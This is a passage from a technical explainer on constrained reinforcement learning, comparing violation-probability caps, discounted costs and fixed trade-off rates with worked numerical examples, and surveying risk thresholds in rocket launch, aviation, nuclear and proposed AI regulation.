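Roy and colleagues let the designer state thresholds directly. The agent incurs a cost of 1 at every step where the behaviour occurs, and dividing the expected total by the number of steps gives a rate between 0 and 1. To keep the agent in lava at most 1% of the time, the designer sets a threshold of 0.01, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty during training until the agent meets it. When costs are on an arbitrary scale, designers may not know what threshold is sensible. Roy and colleagues cite a team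 that first had to train an agent without constraints to learn the range of its costs.

A threshold of 0.01 here limits the probability that a randomly chosen step is in lava, not the probability that an episode includes lava. If an agent has an independent 1% chance of being in lava at each of 100 steps, it meets the threshold, but it touches lava in 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% of episodes. For the marker, limiting the share of steps is clearly right, since looking away once doesn't matter. For lava, it depends on whether a touch slightly reduces the character's health or kills the character.

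Later work has confirmed that penalty weights are hard to choose. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to walk, crawl and squat, and a drone to avoid obstacles. In the squatting task, ordinary training with a well-chosen safety penalty did about as well as their constrained method. But the right weight for the penalty depended heavily on the task, and they saw no clear way to choose it in advance.

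### Training on the count and checking the probability

Belzner and Wirsing train on the violation count as a total cost, but require that N = 0 with at least a given probability. To check a finished policy, they run episodes and record only whether each one contained a violation. They start by treating every violation probability as equally likely and update this belief after each episode. 58 episodes in a row without a violation are then enough for 95% confidence that the violation probability is at most 5%.

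Mestres and colleagues follow a similar approach. They state that a cap on the probability of a collision is not equivalent to a cap on expected total cost, and their theory covers both. But in their experiments the per-episode 0/1 cost tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal was so sparse, so they trained on a per-step cost instead. This cost is 1 − δ/(T + 1) at an unsafe step and −δ/(T + 1) at a safe one, so its expected total is at most 0 exactly when the expected number of unsafe steps, E[N], is at most δ. They smooth the cost so that it starts to rise before the robot reaches the edge of the safe region, and they discount it, which weakens the guarantee slightly. Their training curves show the share of episodes with at least one violation. For the walking robot, that share was far lower than with ordinary training, and the final reward was about the same.

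## Discounted violation costs

Most reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a discounted sum of rewards, and designers often discount the violation cost in the same way. A violation at step t then has a cost of γᵗ instead of 1. With γ = 0.99, the cost is 1 at step 0, 0.37 at step 100, and 0.0066 at step 500.

Let T be the step of the first violation, counting from 0, with T = ∞ if the episode has none. If only the first violation has a cost, the expected discounted cost of a policy π is

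D(π) = E[γᵀ]

where γᵀ is 0 if T = ∞. In an episode with a violation, γᵀ is at most 1, and in any other episode it is 0. It is therefore never larger than the 0/1 cost, so

D(π) ≤ P(π)

Geibel and Wysotzki note the same inequality for their discounted risk. Because D(π) can be lower than the violation probability, a limit of 0.05 on D(π), unlike one on the expected violation count, doesn't guarantee a violation probability of at most 0.05. A policy that is certain to break the rule at step 500 has a violation probability of 1 and a discounted cost of 0.0066. A policy can break the rule in every episode and still satisfy D(π) ≤ 0.05, provided that it never does so before step 299.

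Violations spread over time also shrink. Suppose the chance of a violation is 0.001 at every step, whatever has happened before. The first violation comes at step t with probability 0.999ᵗ · 0.001, so in an endless task

D = 0.001 / (1 − 0.99 · 0.999) ≈ 0.091

With a constant violation risk of 0.001 per step, the true violation probability is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63 over 1,000 steps and 1 over an endless run. Ending the task after 1,000 steps hardly changes the discounted cost D, because later violations add almost nothing to it. Requiring D ≤ 0.05 allows a constant risk of about 0.00053 per step, which produces a violation in about 41% of 1,000-step episodes.

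### A violation before a random stopping time

The discounted cost is also a probability, but of a different event. Suppose that after every step the episode stops with probability 1 − γ, whatever the agent does, and let K be the last step. The episode reaches step t with probability γᵗ. If the first violation would come at step T, it happens before the episode stops with probability γᵀ. Averaging over trajectories gives

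D(π) = P(T ≤ K)

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) prove this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* by averaging the probabilities of a violation by step 0, by step 1, by step 2 and so on. They weight the probability for step h by (1 − γ)γʰ, which is the probability that K = h. Exchanging the order of the sums turns the average into the expected discounted cost.

With γ = 0.99, the episode lasts 100 steps on average. Half of all episodes stop within 69 steps, and only about one in 150 reaches step 500, so a violation that is certain to occur at that step counts as 0.0066. With the constant violation risk of 0.001 per step and a stopping chance of 0.01 per step, the violation comes first in about one episode in eleven.

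A cap on D(π) is sensible if the task does stop at random in this way. For example, a customer may leave a conversation at any moment, or a machine may be taken out of service for reasons unrelated to its behaviour. If the chance of stopping is the same at every step, γ can describe it, and the designer should discount reward for the same reason. Wagener and colleagues point out that a discounted return is the same weighted average of undiscounted returns over different horizons, so the reward and the cap then refer to the same random period. Discounting the cost may also be reasonable if an early violation is worse than a late one.

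Discounting violation costs makes less sense if episodes have a fixed length, or if the designer chose the discount factor γ because the algorithm learned faster with it. Changing γ then changes the safety requirement, even though the task and the rule stay the same.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately uses a random stopping time. Its constraint sets a minimum on the probability of surviving until that time, and the paper distinguishes this average from hard safety at every point. The model converts a violation signal at each step into a chance that the process ends, but this modelled ending need not be a physical failure. A 95% survival probability in the model therefore does not mean a 5% chance of breaking the rule in a real episode.

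### The discounted share of unsafe time

Some designers give every unsafe step a cost of 1, discount these costs, and multiply the total by 1 − γ so that it lies between 0 and 1:

U(π) = (1 − γ) · E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

This is the discounted share of time the agent spends unsafe. It is also the probability that the agent is unsafe at the random stopping time K, whereas D(π) is the probability that the agent has been unsafe at step K or earlier.

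Wagener and colleagues prove that the two are equal in their setting, where an agent that enters an unsafe state never returns to a safe one. If the agent first becomes unsafe at step T, every step from T onwards is unsafe, and the discounted total is γᵀ + γᵀ⁺¹ + … = γᵀ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by 1 − γ leaves γᵀ.

U(π) is smaller if the agent can recover than if it stays unsafe. A single unsafe step at time T contributes (1 − γ)γᵀ, which is a hundredth of γᵀ when γ = 0.99. A collision that lasts 20 steps contributes (1 − 0.99²⁰)γᵀ ≈ 0.18γᵀ. A robot that bumps into someone at step 0 of every episode and is safe afterwards has U = 0.01, so it satisfies a limit of 0.05 without delaying the violation.

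### Converting a discounted cap

A limit on D(π) can guarantee the real cap if no violation can happen after some known step H. Then T ≤ H in every episode with a violation, so γᵀ is at least γᴴ. Taking expected values gives D(π) ≥ γᴴ · P(π), and therefore

D(π) ≤ P(π) ≤ D(π)/γᴴ

To guarantee P(π) ≤ δ, the designer can require D(π) ≤ δγᴴ. For δ = 0.05, H = 500 and γ = 0.99, this limit is

0.05 · 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00033

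The limit is no stricter than necessary for a policy whose violations all come at step 500, which may break the rule in the full 5% of episodes. But if a policy's violations all come at step 0, it may break the rule in only 0.033% of episodes, about one in 3,000. The designer has to choose one limit for every policy, and a violation at step 0 uses up about 150 times as much of the allowance as one at step 500.

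Raising γ reduces the problem. For the same task, the limit is about 0.018 with γ = 0.998 and about 0.048 with γ = 0.9999. But the algorithm then has to account for much more distant rewards and costs, which usually slows learning.

If the state includes the step number, the designer can also make the expected discounted cost exactly equal to the violation probability without changing γ. To do this, they set the cost of a first violation at step t to γ⁻ᵗ, which the discount γᵗ reduces to 1. In this example, a first violation at step 500 would have a cost of 152 before discounting, so a few rare episodes could strongly affect what the agent learns. In an endless task, the costs would grow without limit.

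### Discounting the reward but not the risk

Another option is to discount the reward but not the violation cost. The constraint then limits the true violation probability, but the problem is harder to solve with standard methods.

Suppose the designer subtracts λ units of reward per unit of violation probability. If cₜ is the cost of a first violation at step t, the agent maximises

E[(r₀ − λc₀) + (γr₁ − λc₁) + (γ²r₂ − λc₂) + …]

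If the costs had the same discount as the rewards, each bracket would be γᵗ(rₜ − λcₜ), and rₜ − λcₜ would be an ordinary reward. When only the rewards are discounted, the penalty for a violation stays the same at every step while the rewards count for less and less. No reward that depends only on the current situation gives this sum when discounted by γ.

The best choice in a given situation may therefore depend on the time. Suppose λ = 50, γ = 0.99, and once per episode, at an unpredictable step, the agent gets an opportunity to earn a reward of 1 with a 0.01 chance of a violation. The expected penalty is 0.5. Accepting is worthwhile as long as 0.99ᵗ is above 0.5, so the agent should accept up to step 68 and refuse after that. A policy that doesn't depend on the time cannot do this, because the opportunity is the same at every step.

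Geibel and Wysotzki met this difficulty in their learning algorithm, which multiplies the reward by a weight ξ and subtracts the undiscounted risk. The algorithm searches only deterministic policies that do not depend on time, and these generally do not include the best policy for the weighted sum. Geibel and Wysotzki warn that learning may oscillate between policies and never settle. They suggest learning with a discounted risk but using the true risk to decide whether a policy satisfies the cap, which requires the agent to keep two risk estimates for every state.

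They tried both versions on their six-by-six grid. Each move has a 0.21 chance of going astray, split equally among the other three directions, so an agent walking beside a dangerous edge has a 0.07 chance per move of slipping onto it. From a square two moves from the nearby goal, the policy with the lowest risk heads for the distant goal, six moves away. With γ = 0.9, if every move succeeds, the reward of 1 is discounted to 0.59 at the distant goal, compared with 0.9 at the nearby one.

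The algorithm starts at ξ = 0, which gives the policy with the lowest risk, and increases ξ step by step until the risk of some starting square exceeds the cap. It stopped at ξ = 0.64, with a policy between the lowest-risk one and the one that maximises reward alone. The version with discounted risk found the same policy.

Geibel and Wysotzki had expected oscillations, but the algorithm settled. They attribute this to a learning rate that shrinks towards zero, which would make the policy settle even if it was not the best one. The experiment therefore shows that the method can find an acceptable policy on a small grid, but not that the mismatch between the discounts is harmless.

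More theory is available when both discount factors are below 1. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* (1999), give an algorithm that computes an optimal policy for one discounted cost under a limit on another. As Geibel and Wysotzki summarise it, some optimal policy depends on the time, and possibly on chance, up to some step n, and then follows one fixed deterministic rule. This makes sense because the quantity with the smaller discount factor eventually becomes negligible next to the other. The algorithm doesn't cover an undiscounted risk, whose discount factor is 1.

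Deciding whether any policy meets all the constraints can be NP-hard when each constraint has its own discount factor. Szepesvári's *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* cites a theorem that Eugene Feinberg published in 2000, which shows this for problems with m states and 2m − 1 constraints. With a single discount factor, the same question is a system of linear inequalities, which a computer can usually solve quickly.

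The abstract of Feinberg's *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* limits the result to policies that ignore the time, or to those that are also deterministic. The proof uses the problem of finding a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. Szepesvári explains the connection for the simpler case of one discount factor and deterministic policies. An agent that returns to the starting point every N steps, and earns 1 each time it leaves, has a discounted return of 1/(1 − γᴺ). Requiring exactly this return forces the agent to follow a loop of length N, which is the route sought if the network has N points. A single violation cap needs only two discount factors, so this theorem does not show that it is intractable.

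Cordiano and colleagues remove the mismatch between an undiscounted risk and a discounted cost by adding the current discount to the state. They define φ₀ = 1 and φₜ₊₁ = γφₜ, so φₜ = γᵗ. They multiply each step's running cost by φₜ, then sum the results without further discounting, just as they sum the first-violation costs. Because φ encodes how much time has passed, the policy can take a risk early and refuse the same risk later without a separate clock.

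### Rules for endless tasks

A discounted reward might still lead to the right policy even if its value differs from the violation probability, because it only has to rank the best policy first. Researchers have studied whether this is possible for rules written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about infinite sequences, such as "never enter an unsafe state" or "eventually reach the goal". The aim is to maximise the probability that the rule is satisfied.

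Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that no discounted reward does this in every environment when the designer knows the states and actions but not the transition probabilities. For "eventually reach the goal", they construct a small task where every combination of reward and discount factor fails for some transition probabilities. This holds even if the reward depends on the whole history, so adding a violation flag doesn't help. The proof adapts easily to "never enter an unsafe state".

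Their task has two options. The first leads straight to the goal or, with a small probability, to a dead end. The second leads to a waiting state, which the agent leaves for the goal with a small probability at each step. If the agent could never leave the waiting state, the first option would be better, so the reward has to favour it by some margin. If the chance of leaving is instead tiny but positive, the second option reaches the goal with probability 1, but so late that its discounted reward hardly changes. If the chance of the dead end is small enough, the reward still favours the first option, even though it is now the worse one.

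Suppose option A has a 0.01 chance of violating a safety rule at step 0 and is safe afterwards, while option B has a 0.00001 chance at every step, forever. The violation probabilities are 0.01 for A and 1 for B. With γ = 0.99, the discounted costs are 0.01 for A and about 0.001 for B, so the agent prefers B, which is certain to break the rule. Raising γ to 0.99999 increases B's discounted cost to 0.5 and corrects the ranking. But if B's risk is 0.00000001 per step, its discounted cost is again about 0.001 and the ranking is wrong again.

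Alur and colleagues restate an earlier result that for any given environment, a large enough γ works. How large it must be depends on the transition probabilities, which may be unknown. If the designer knows them, they can choose γ accordingly. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) takes this approach for planning problems in which the agent sees only part of the state. No discounted reward represents safety exactly, but the paper proves that the approximation becomes as accurate as desired as γ approaches 1. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes a family of methods for LTL rules that become correct only in a limit of their settings, which no actual run can reach.

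Rewards without ordinary discounting can avoid the problem. Alur and colleagues show that a long-run average reward works for both kinds of rule. For safety, the agent earns 1 at every step before the first violation and 0 from then on. Over an endless run, the average is 1 if no violation ever happens and 0 if one does, however late, so its expected value is the probability of staying safe.

*RECREG* (2026), a paper on recovering from unsafe situations during learning, starts discounting only after the violation. Before that, the discount factor is 1 and the cost is 0. From the violation onwards, each step costs 1 with a discount factor γ below 1, so every unsafe run has a total cost of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) and every safe run has a total cost of 0. Multiplying by 1 − γ gives the 0/1 cost, and delaying a violation no longer reduces its total cost. The impossibility proof doesn't apply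 because it assumes a discount factor below 1 in every state.

### How much an agent would have to learn

These exact formulations still leave a learning problem. Suppose an agent has two machines and must run one of them forever. One never fails, while the other fails with a tiny probability p at each step, so running it forever leads to a failure with probability 1. If p is small enough, the agent may test both machines for a long time, see no failure, and be unable to tell which one is safe.

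Alur and colleagues use a pair of environments like this to prove that no algorithm has a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee for safety rules in endless tasks. Such a guarantee would set a limit on the number of mistakes that does not depend on the transition probabilities. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove more broadly that an LTL rule is learnable in a similar sense exactly when some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it.

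They also calculate how many samples an algorithm needs in their hardest examples. After N samples, the probability of having seen no informative event is at least (1 − p)ᴺ, and without one the agent can only guess, which is wrong half the time in at least one of the two environments. If the algorithm may fail with probability at most α, it therefore needs

N ≥ log(2α)/log(1 − p)

For α = 0.1 and p = 0.001, this is about 1,600 samples. For p = 0.000001, it is about 1.6 million, and it grows without limit as p approaches 0. Yang and colleagues also ran several published algorithms on such examples. With enough samples, each almost always found a good policy, but the number it needed rose steeply as p fell.

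This difficulty remains with a cap of 5%. In the example with two machines, the safe choice has a violation probability of 0 and the faulty one has 1, so finding a policy that respects the cap is as hard as finding a nearly optimal one. Discounted rewards have PAC guarantees because a small error in the transition probabilities has only a small effect on a discounted total. For the same reason, the discounted total is nearly the same for a machine that never fails and one that fails very late.

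The rule is learnable when episodes have a fixed length, because whether a run contains a violation in its first 1,000 steps is settled after 1,000 steps. For endless tasks, Yang and colleagues list other ways to make it learnable, such as knowing a lower limit on every non-zero transition probability. For example, an agent that knows p is at least 0.001 can work out how long it has to test.

### Caps over an infinite horizon

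Cordiano and colleagues cap the true violation probability over an infinite horizon, assuming they know how the system behaves. Such a cap requires the risk to fade over time, but they show that the random disturbances need not be limited in size, although control engineers often assume they are.

Their example is a system that a controller can steer towards a target so that the expected squared distance at step t is at most cρᵗ times the squared starting distance, with ρ below 1. If a violation requires a squared distance of at least a, Markov's inequality limits the risk at each step, and adding up all the steps gives

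P(π) ≤ c · (squared starting distance) / (a(1 − ρ))

With c = 1, a squared starting distance of 1, ρ = 0.5 and a = 40, the violation probability over the entire future is at most 1/(40 · 0.5) = 0.05. Such a bound can hold if the disturbances weaken as the system approaches its target or as time passes.

Lu and Yi also study an infinite horizon, but they discount inside the event whose probability they limit:

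P(c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ

Here d is a safety budget, and a run counts as a violation only if its discounted total cost exceeds d. If d = 0 and every unsafe step has a positive cost, the constraint caps the true violation probability. If d is positive, late harm may not count at all. Suppose γ = 0.99, d = 1 and every unsafe step has a cost of 1. A run that becomes unsafe at step 459 and stays unsafe forever has a discounted total cost of just under 1, so it is within the budget. A policy that produces such a run every time therefore satisfies the constraint for any δ.

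## A trade-off rate and a hard cap

A designer who can calculate the violation probability still has to decide how it should count against reward. One option is to subtract a fixed amount of reward per unit of violation probability:

maximise J(π) − λ · P(π)

The trade-off rate between expected reward and violation probability is λ. Raising the probability from 0 to 1 makes a violation certain, so λ is also the amount of reward that one violation cancels. With λ = 20, the designer would give up 0.2 of expected reward to lower the violation probability by one percentage point, whether from 50% to 49% or from 1% to 0.

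The other option is the cap, which requires P(π) ≤ δ and leaves J(π) as the only thing to maximise.

In finance, a cap like this is a limit on "value at risk". Tangri and Calliess define a policy's value at risk as the smallest amount that its total cost exceeds with probability at most δ. Keeping that amount below a limit is the same as requiring that the total cost exceed the limit with probability at most δ. An investor might use such a cap to limit the chance of a margin call, a broker's demand for more money.

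### Indifference lines

Suppose we plot each policy as a point, with violation probability on the horizontal axis and expected reward on the vertical axis. An indifference line joins points that the designer considers equally good.

With a trade-off rate λ, equally good policies lie on a line J = constant + λP, where J is the reward and P is the violation probability. These lines are parallel, with slope λ. If λ = 20, a reward of 2 with a violation probability of 0.02 is as good as a reward of 3 with a violation probability of 0.07. The best policy is the one on the highest line.

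With a cap of 0.05, the lines are horizontal and stop at P = 0.05. A reward of 2 is equally good with a violation probability of 0 or 0.05, and a reward of 2.01 at 0.05 is better than a reward of 2 at 0. The designer rejects any policy above 0.05, whatever its reward, even one with a reward of 1,000 at 0.051. The cap also doesn't rank the policies that break it. If every policy breaks it, the designer needs another rule for choosing between them.

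### An example with a smooth trade-off

Suppose an agent can choose its violation probability p and earns an expected reward of 10√p. A probability of 1% earns 1, 4% earns 2, and 9% earns 3, so each further unit of reward requires a larger increase in p than the last.

With a trade-off rate, the agent maximises 10√p − λp. The slope of this expression is 5/√p − λ, which is positive for small p and negative for large p. The maximum is where the slope is 0:

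√p = 5/λ, so p = 25/λ²

To get p = 0.05, the designer needs λ = 5/√0.05 ≈ 22.4. The agent then earns 10√0.05 ≈ 2.24. Capping p at 0.05 gives the same result, because reward here always increases with p and the agent therefore raises p to the cap.

Now suppose the danger of every action changes by a factor k, while its reward stays the same. An action that used to have a violation probability of p/k now has a violation probability of p, so accepting p earns 10√(p/k). With the rate, the agent stops where the slope of this reward equals λ:

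5/√(kp) = λ, so p = 25/(kλ²) = 0.05/k

With a fixed trade-off rate, p is 0.10 if every action becomes half as dangerous (k = 1/2) and 0.025 if every action becomes twice as dangerous (k = 2). With the cap, p is 0.05 in both cases and the reward is 10√(0.05/k).

| Danger of every action | Violation probability with the rate | Reward with the rate | Violation probability with the cap | Reward with the cap |
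|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.10 | 4.47 | 0.05 | 3.16 |
| Unchanged | 0.05 | 2.24 | 0.05 | 2.24 |
| Double | 0.025 | 1.12 | 0.05 | 1.58 |

Under the trade-off rate, making every action safer doubles the violation probability. If the agent kept its old behaviour, the probability would fall to 0.025, but a little more risk would then earn reward at a rate of 44.7 per unit of risk. The penalty is still only 22.4 per unit, so the agent moves to riskier actions until the extra reward per unit of risk falls to 22.4. Someone who wanted violations to stay rare would not welcome this, but someone who considers a violation as bad as losing 22.4 in reward should, because the extra reward is 2.24 and the extra expected harm is equivalent to losing only 1.12.

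When actions become safer, the capped agent also takes riskier ones, but only until its violation probability is back at 0.05. When actions become more dangerous, it keeps that probability at 0.05, while the agent with the trade-off rate halves its own.

### The shadow price

Let R(δ) be the highest expected reward under a cap of δ. The shadow price of the cap is the slope of R at δ, or how fast the highest expected reward rises as the designer loosens the cap. In the original example, R(δ) = 10√δ, so the shadow price is 5/√δ, which is 22.4 at δ = 0.05. Loosening the cap from 5% to 6% would raise the highest expected reward from 2.236 to 2.449, an increase of 0.213, which is close to 0.01 · 22.4 = 0.224.

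If the cap does not bind, its shadow price is 0. The delivery robot's fast route has a violation probability of 0.10, so under a cap of 0.20 the robot can always take it, and a looser cap would not increase its reward.

Chen and colleagues define the shadow price of their step-level limit, κ, by a calculation that also works for a cap. For each λ, find the highest value of J(π) − λ(P(π) − δ) over all policies, including those that break the cap. This value is never below R(δ), because any policy that respects the cap has P(π) − δ ≤ 0 and so loses nothing from the second term. Then choose the λ that makes the value as low as possible. In the example, the value for a given λ is

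25/λ + λδ

which is lowest at λ = 5/√δ. At δ = 0.05, this gives λ = 22.4 and a value of 2.24, exactly the reward under the cap.

The designer chose the cap and the rewards, and the shadow price came out of the calculation. It measures the rate at which reward falls as the cap is tightened, so it changes with the problem. Tightening the cap to 1% raises it to 50, and doubling all the rewards doubles it to 44.7. It rises to 31.6 if every action becomes half as dangerous and falls to 15.8 if every action becomes twice as dangerous. A violation is equally harmful in all these cases, so the shadow price is not the designer's valuation of a violation. If it were, hitting someone would matter less in a more dangerous building, which makes no sense.

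A designer who finds that a slightly looser cap would allow much more reward may want to reconsider the cap or look for a safer way to earn that reward. In this example, using the shadow price as the trade-off rate also gives the capped optimum, but Chen and colleagues warn that in general no fixed rate is guaranteed to do so.

### The case for a rate

A trade-off rate gives the agent a reason to reduce risk at every level. Suppose one policy earns 2.23 with a violation probability of 0.05 and another earns 2.22 with a violation probability of 0.01. With a cap of 0.05, the agent chooses the riskier policy to gain 0.01 of reward. With a rate of 22.4, it chooses the safer one, because the difference in risk is worth about 0.9 of reward. A rate also makes the agent more careful when reducing risk requires giving up less reward, even if its risk is already far below any limit a regulator would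 set.

A trade-off rate suits harms, such as broken parcels or fraud losses, that people can add up and compare with benefits. If the reward is in dollars and each violation causes a loss of $20,000, then λ = 20,000, and lowering the violation probability by one percentage point is worth $200.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to add up the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the probability of success and the average harm of a success, then subtract the harm that would have occurred without AI. The average harm converts a probability into an amount of damage, as λ does. But they compare the total with a benchmark of $1 billion, which serves as a limit on expected harm.

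Their figures also show how uncertain such a calculation can be. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion, which they treat as a lower bound. Many of their other inputs are their own assumptions. For biological weapons, they conclude that the evidence is too thin to support a numerical threshold, so a designer who wants a trade-off rate for that kind of harm would have very little evidence for choosing λ.

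### The case for a cap

With a cap, the designer can state an acceptable risk without assigning the harm a numerical penalty. Geibel and Wysotzki gave this as one reason for not handling a deadly explosion with a large negative reward. The 10√p example illustrates their other objection, that the designer would not know the remaining risk. A penalty of 100 per violation gives a violation probability of 25/100² = 0.0025, but the designer can calculate this only by knowing how much reward is achievable at each level of risk. If every action is actually a tenth as dangerous as the designer thinks, the same penalty gives a violation probability of 0.025.

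A designer can try different penalties and measure the results. But Tangri and Calliess argue that this tuning may require too many resources, and that a penalty chosen in advance may produce an unsafe policy or prevent the agent from learning. They consider a hard constraint more natural when the system can be used only if the probability of catastrophic failure stays within a limit.

A cap also separates the decision about how much risk is acceptable from the work of keeping within that limit. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a certification procedure for AI systems that relies on this separation. A public authority fixes the acceptable failure probability δ and the range of conditions in which it applies. Levy and Perl call this a value judgement and compare it to setting a speed limit, which reflects the level of accidents that society tolerates in exchange for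 mobility. Developers then test the system and calculate an upper bound on its failure probability. The system passes if the bound is no higher than δ, and anyone can repeat the test.

A trade-off rate is harder to check than a hard cap. An auditor can measure a policy's violation probability, but judging whether the agent gave the right weight to risk also requires knowing which other policies were available and what reward they would have earned.

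Smaller caps are harder to audit. For a cap of 5%, 90 independent episodes without a violation are enough for 99% confidence, since 0.95⁹⁰ is just under 0.01. Levy and Perl illustrate their procedure with an automatic braking system and δ = 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation, a figure they take from aviation. The same test would then need about 4.6 billion hours without a failure, or about 525,000 years of continuous driving. They suggest calculating the sample size with Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average is likely to be from its true value. For a bound of 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence, this gives about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, even if none of them fails.

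Their method also assumes that the network's highest score for a wrong answer follows a normal distribution, at least after a mathematical transformation. They acknowledge that the method may be unable to provide a valid certificate when this assumption is false. The braking example is a proof of concept, and they have not yet certified a deployed system. It is therefore still hard to verify that a system meets a very small cap.

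### Strict priority for safety

A third demand is to make the violation probability as low as possible and use reward only to choose between policies that are equally safe. No gain in reward can then justify any increase in risk, even from 0.0100 to 0.0101. The plot of reward against violation probability has no indifference lines under this demand, because no two different points are equally good.

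Tangri and Calliess describe their aim as first satisfying a bound on the probability of failure and only then maximising reward. This is a cap, although it sounds like strict priority, because the agent has no reason to lower the risk further once it has met the bound. Strict priority can greatly reduce reward. Under it, the lowest-risk policy in the 10√p example has a violation probability of 0 and earns nothing, and the delivery robot would always take the slow route.

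Strict priority is the same as a cap of 0 if some policy has no risk. If the lowest achievable violation probability is 0.02, no policy satisfies a cap of 0, while strict priority selects the best of the policies at 0.02. A very large trade-off rate comes close to strict priority but need not reach it. In the example, p = 25/λ² is positive for every λ, so even a penalty of 1,000 leaves a violation probability of 0.000025.

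### Probability limits in force

Under the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety criteria*, as in force in August 2026, an operator may start a rocket launch only if the probability of a casualty is at most 1 in 1,000,000 for any individual member of the public. For workers at neighbouring operations, the limit is 1 in 100,000. The limit for the public does not depend on the payload's value, so an operator cannot justify a higher risk by the importance of the mission.

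The rule also limits the expected number of casualties among the public to 0.0001 per launch. Without this collective limit, a million people could each face the maximum allowed individual risk, a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of injury, and the expected number of casualties would be 1. With it, at most 100 people can face that maximum risk. By Markov's inequality, the collective limit also keeps the probability of any public casualty at or below 0.0001.

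*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives risk thresholds from two other industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year is "unacceptable", and one below 10⁻⁶ is "broadly acceptable". These numbers are hard to compare directly because they concern different events and periods. At the aviation limit, the probability of such a failure on a ten-hour flight is about 10⁻⁸.

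Regulators can also combine a limit with pressure to reduce the remaining risk. *Open Problems* describes the principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An operator who follows it has to weigh the costs and benefits of further precautions even after meeting a numerical limit, which is close to using a cap together with a trade-off rate.

### Probability thresholds for AI

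According to *Open Problems*, developers of the most advanced AI systems have mostly set thresholds for capabilities instead, such as a certain level of skill at cyberattacks, and they introduce extra safeguards when a system reaches one. A capability threshold does not give the probability of harm, which also depends on who uses the system and for what.

Some proposals would limit the probability of harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) sorts AI systems by whether they are strongly autonomous, general and intelligent. For systems with two of these traits, companies would have to show that the risk of major harm is below a level approved by national authorities. The institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, compares this to a requirement that US nuclear plants have an annual meltdown risk below one in a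 million, but it does not propose a number for AI. For systems with all three traits, it would instead require a mathematical proof of controllability.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made a similar comparison, reported in Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). He said that European nuclear plants must keep their failure risk below one in 10 million per year, while some AI companies publicly put the risk of human extinction from their technology at 10–20%. He concluded that the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million".

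That factor does not follow from the nuclear figure, since 10–20% is only one to two million times one in 10 million. It fits better with a limit Russell gave in testimony quoted by PC Gamer, where he said humanity would accept an extinction risk closer to 1 in 100 million per year. That limit is annual, while the companies' estimates come without a period. A 20% risk spread evenly over 20 years would be about 1% per year, still a million times Russell's limit.

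Extinction risk also cannot be estimated by running many episodes and counting violations. The 10–20% figures are expert judgements, so a regulator who adopted Russell's limit would need another way to decide whether a system met it.

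## Why no single reward reproduces the cap

The delivery robot's slow route earns 6 and never leads to a collision. Its fast route earns 10 and leads to a collision in 10% of episodes. If the robot takes the fast route with probability p, then

J = 6 + 4p and P = 0.10p

A cap of 0.05 allows any p up to 0.5. Expected reward rises with p, so the only optimal policy under the cap has p = 0.5. The robot tosses a fair coin at the start of each episode and takes the fast route on heads. This policy has an expected reward of 8 and a violation probability of exactly 0.05.

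With a trade-off rate, the robot maximises

J − λP = 6 + (4 − 0.10λ)p

This score is linear in p. If λ is below 40, the score rises with p, so the best choice is p = 1, the fast route every time. If λ is above 40, the score falls as p rises, so the best choice is p = 0, the slow route every time. At λ = 40, every policy scores 6.

| λ | Slow route | Coin toss | Fast route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
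| 39 | 6 | 6.05 | 6.1 |
| 40 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 41 | 6 | 5.95 | 5.9 |
| 60 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The coin toss always scores halfway between the two routes, so it is never the single best choice. If a designer sees too many collisions at λ = 39 and raises the rate to 41, the robot's violation probability drops straight from 0.10 to 0, and its reward falls from 10 to 6.

### A middle route that no rate selects

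Some designers can't use a policy that chooses actions at random. Szepesvári's *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives the example of a website that randomly chooses what each customer sees, which makes its decisions hard to explain and reproduce. He thinks self-driving cars would have the same problem.

Suppose the robot must take the same route in every episode and also has a middle route with a reward of 7 and a violation probability of 0.04. Under a cap of 0.05, the middle route is the best choice, since the slow route earns less and the fast route exceeds the cap.

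With a trade-off rate λ, the middle route scores 7 − 0.04λ. It beats the slow route only if 7 − 0.04λ > 6, so λ must be below 25. It beats the fast route only if 7 − 0.04λ > 10 − 0.10λ, so λ must be above 50. No rate satisfies both conditions, so the middle route never beats both of the others.

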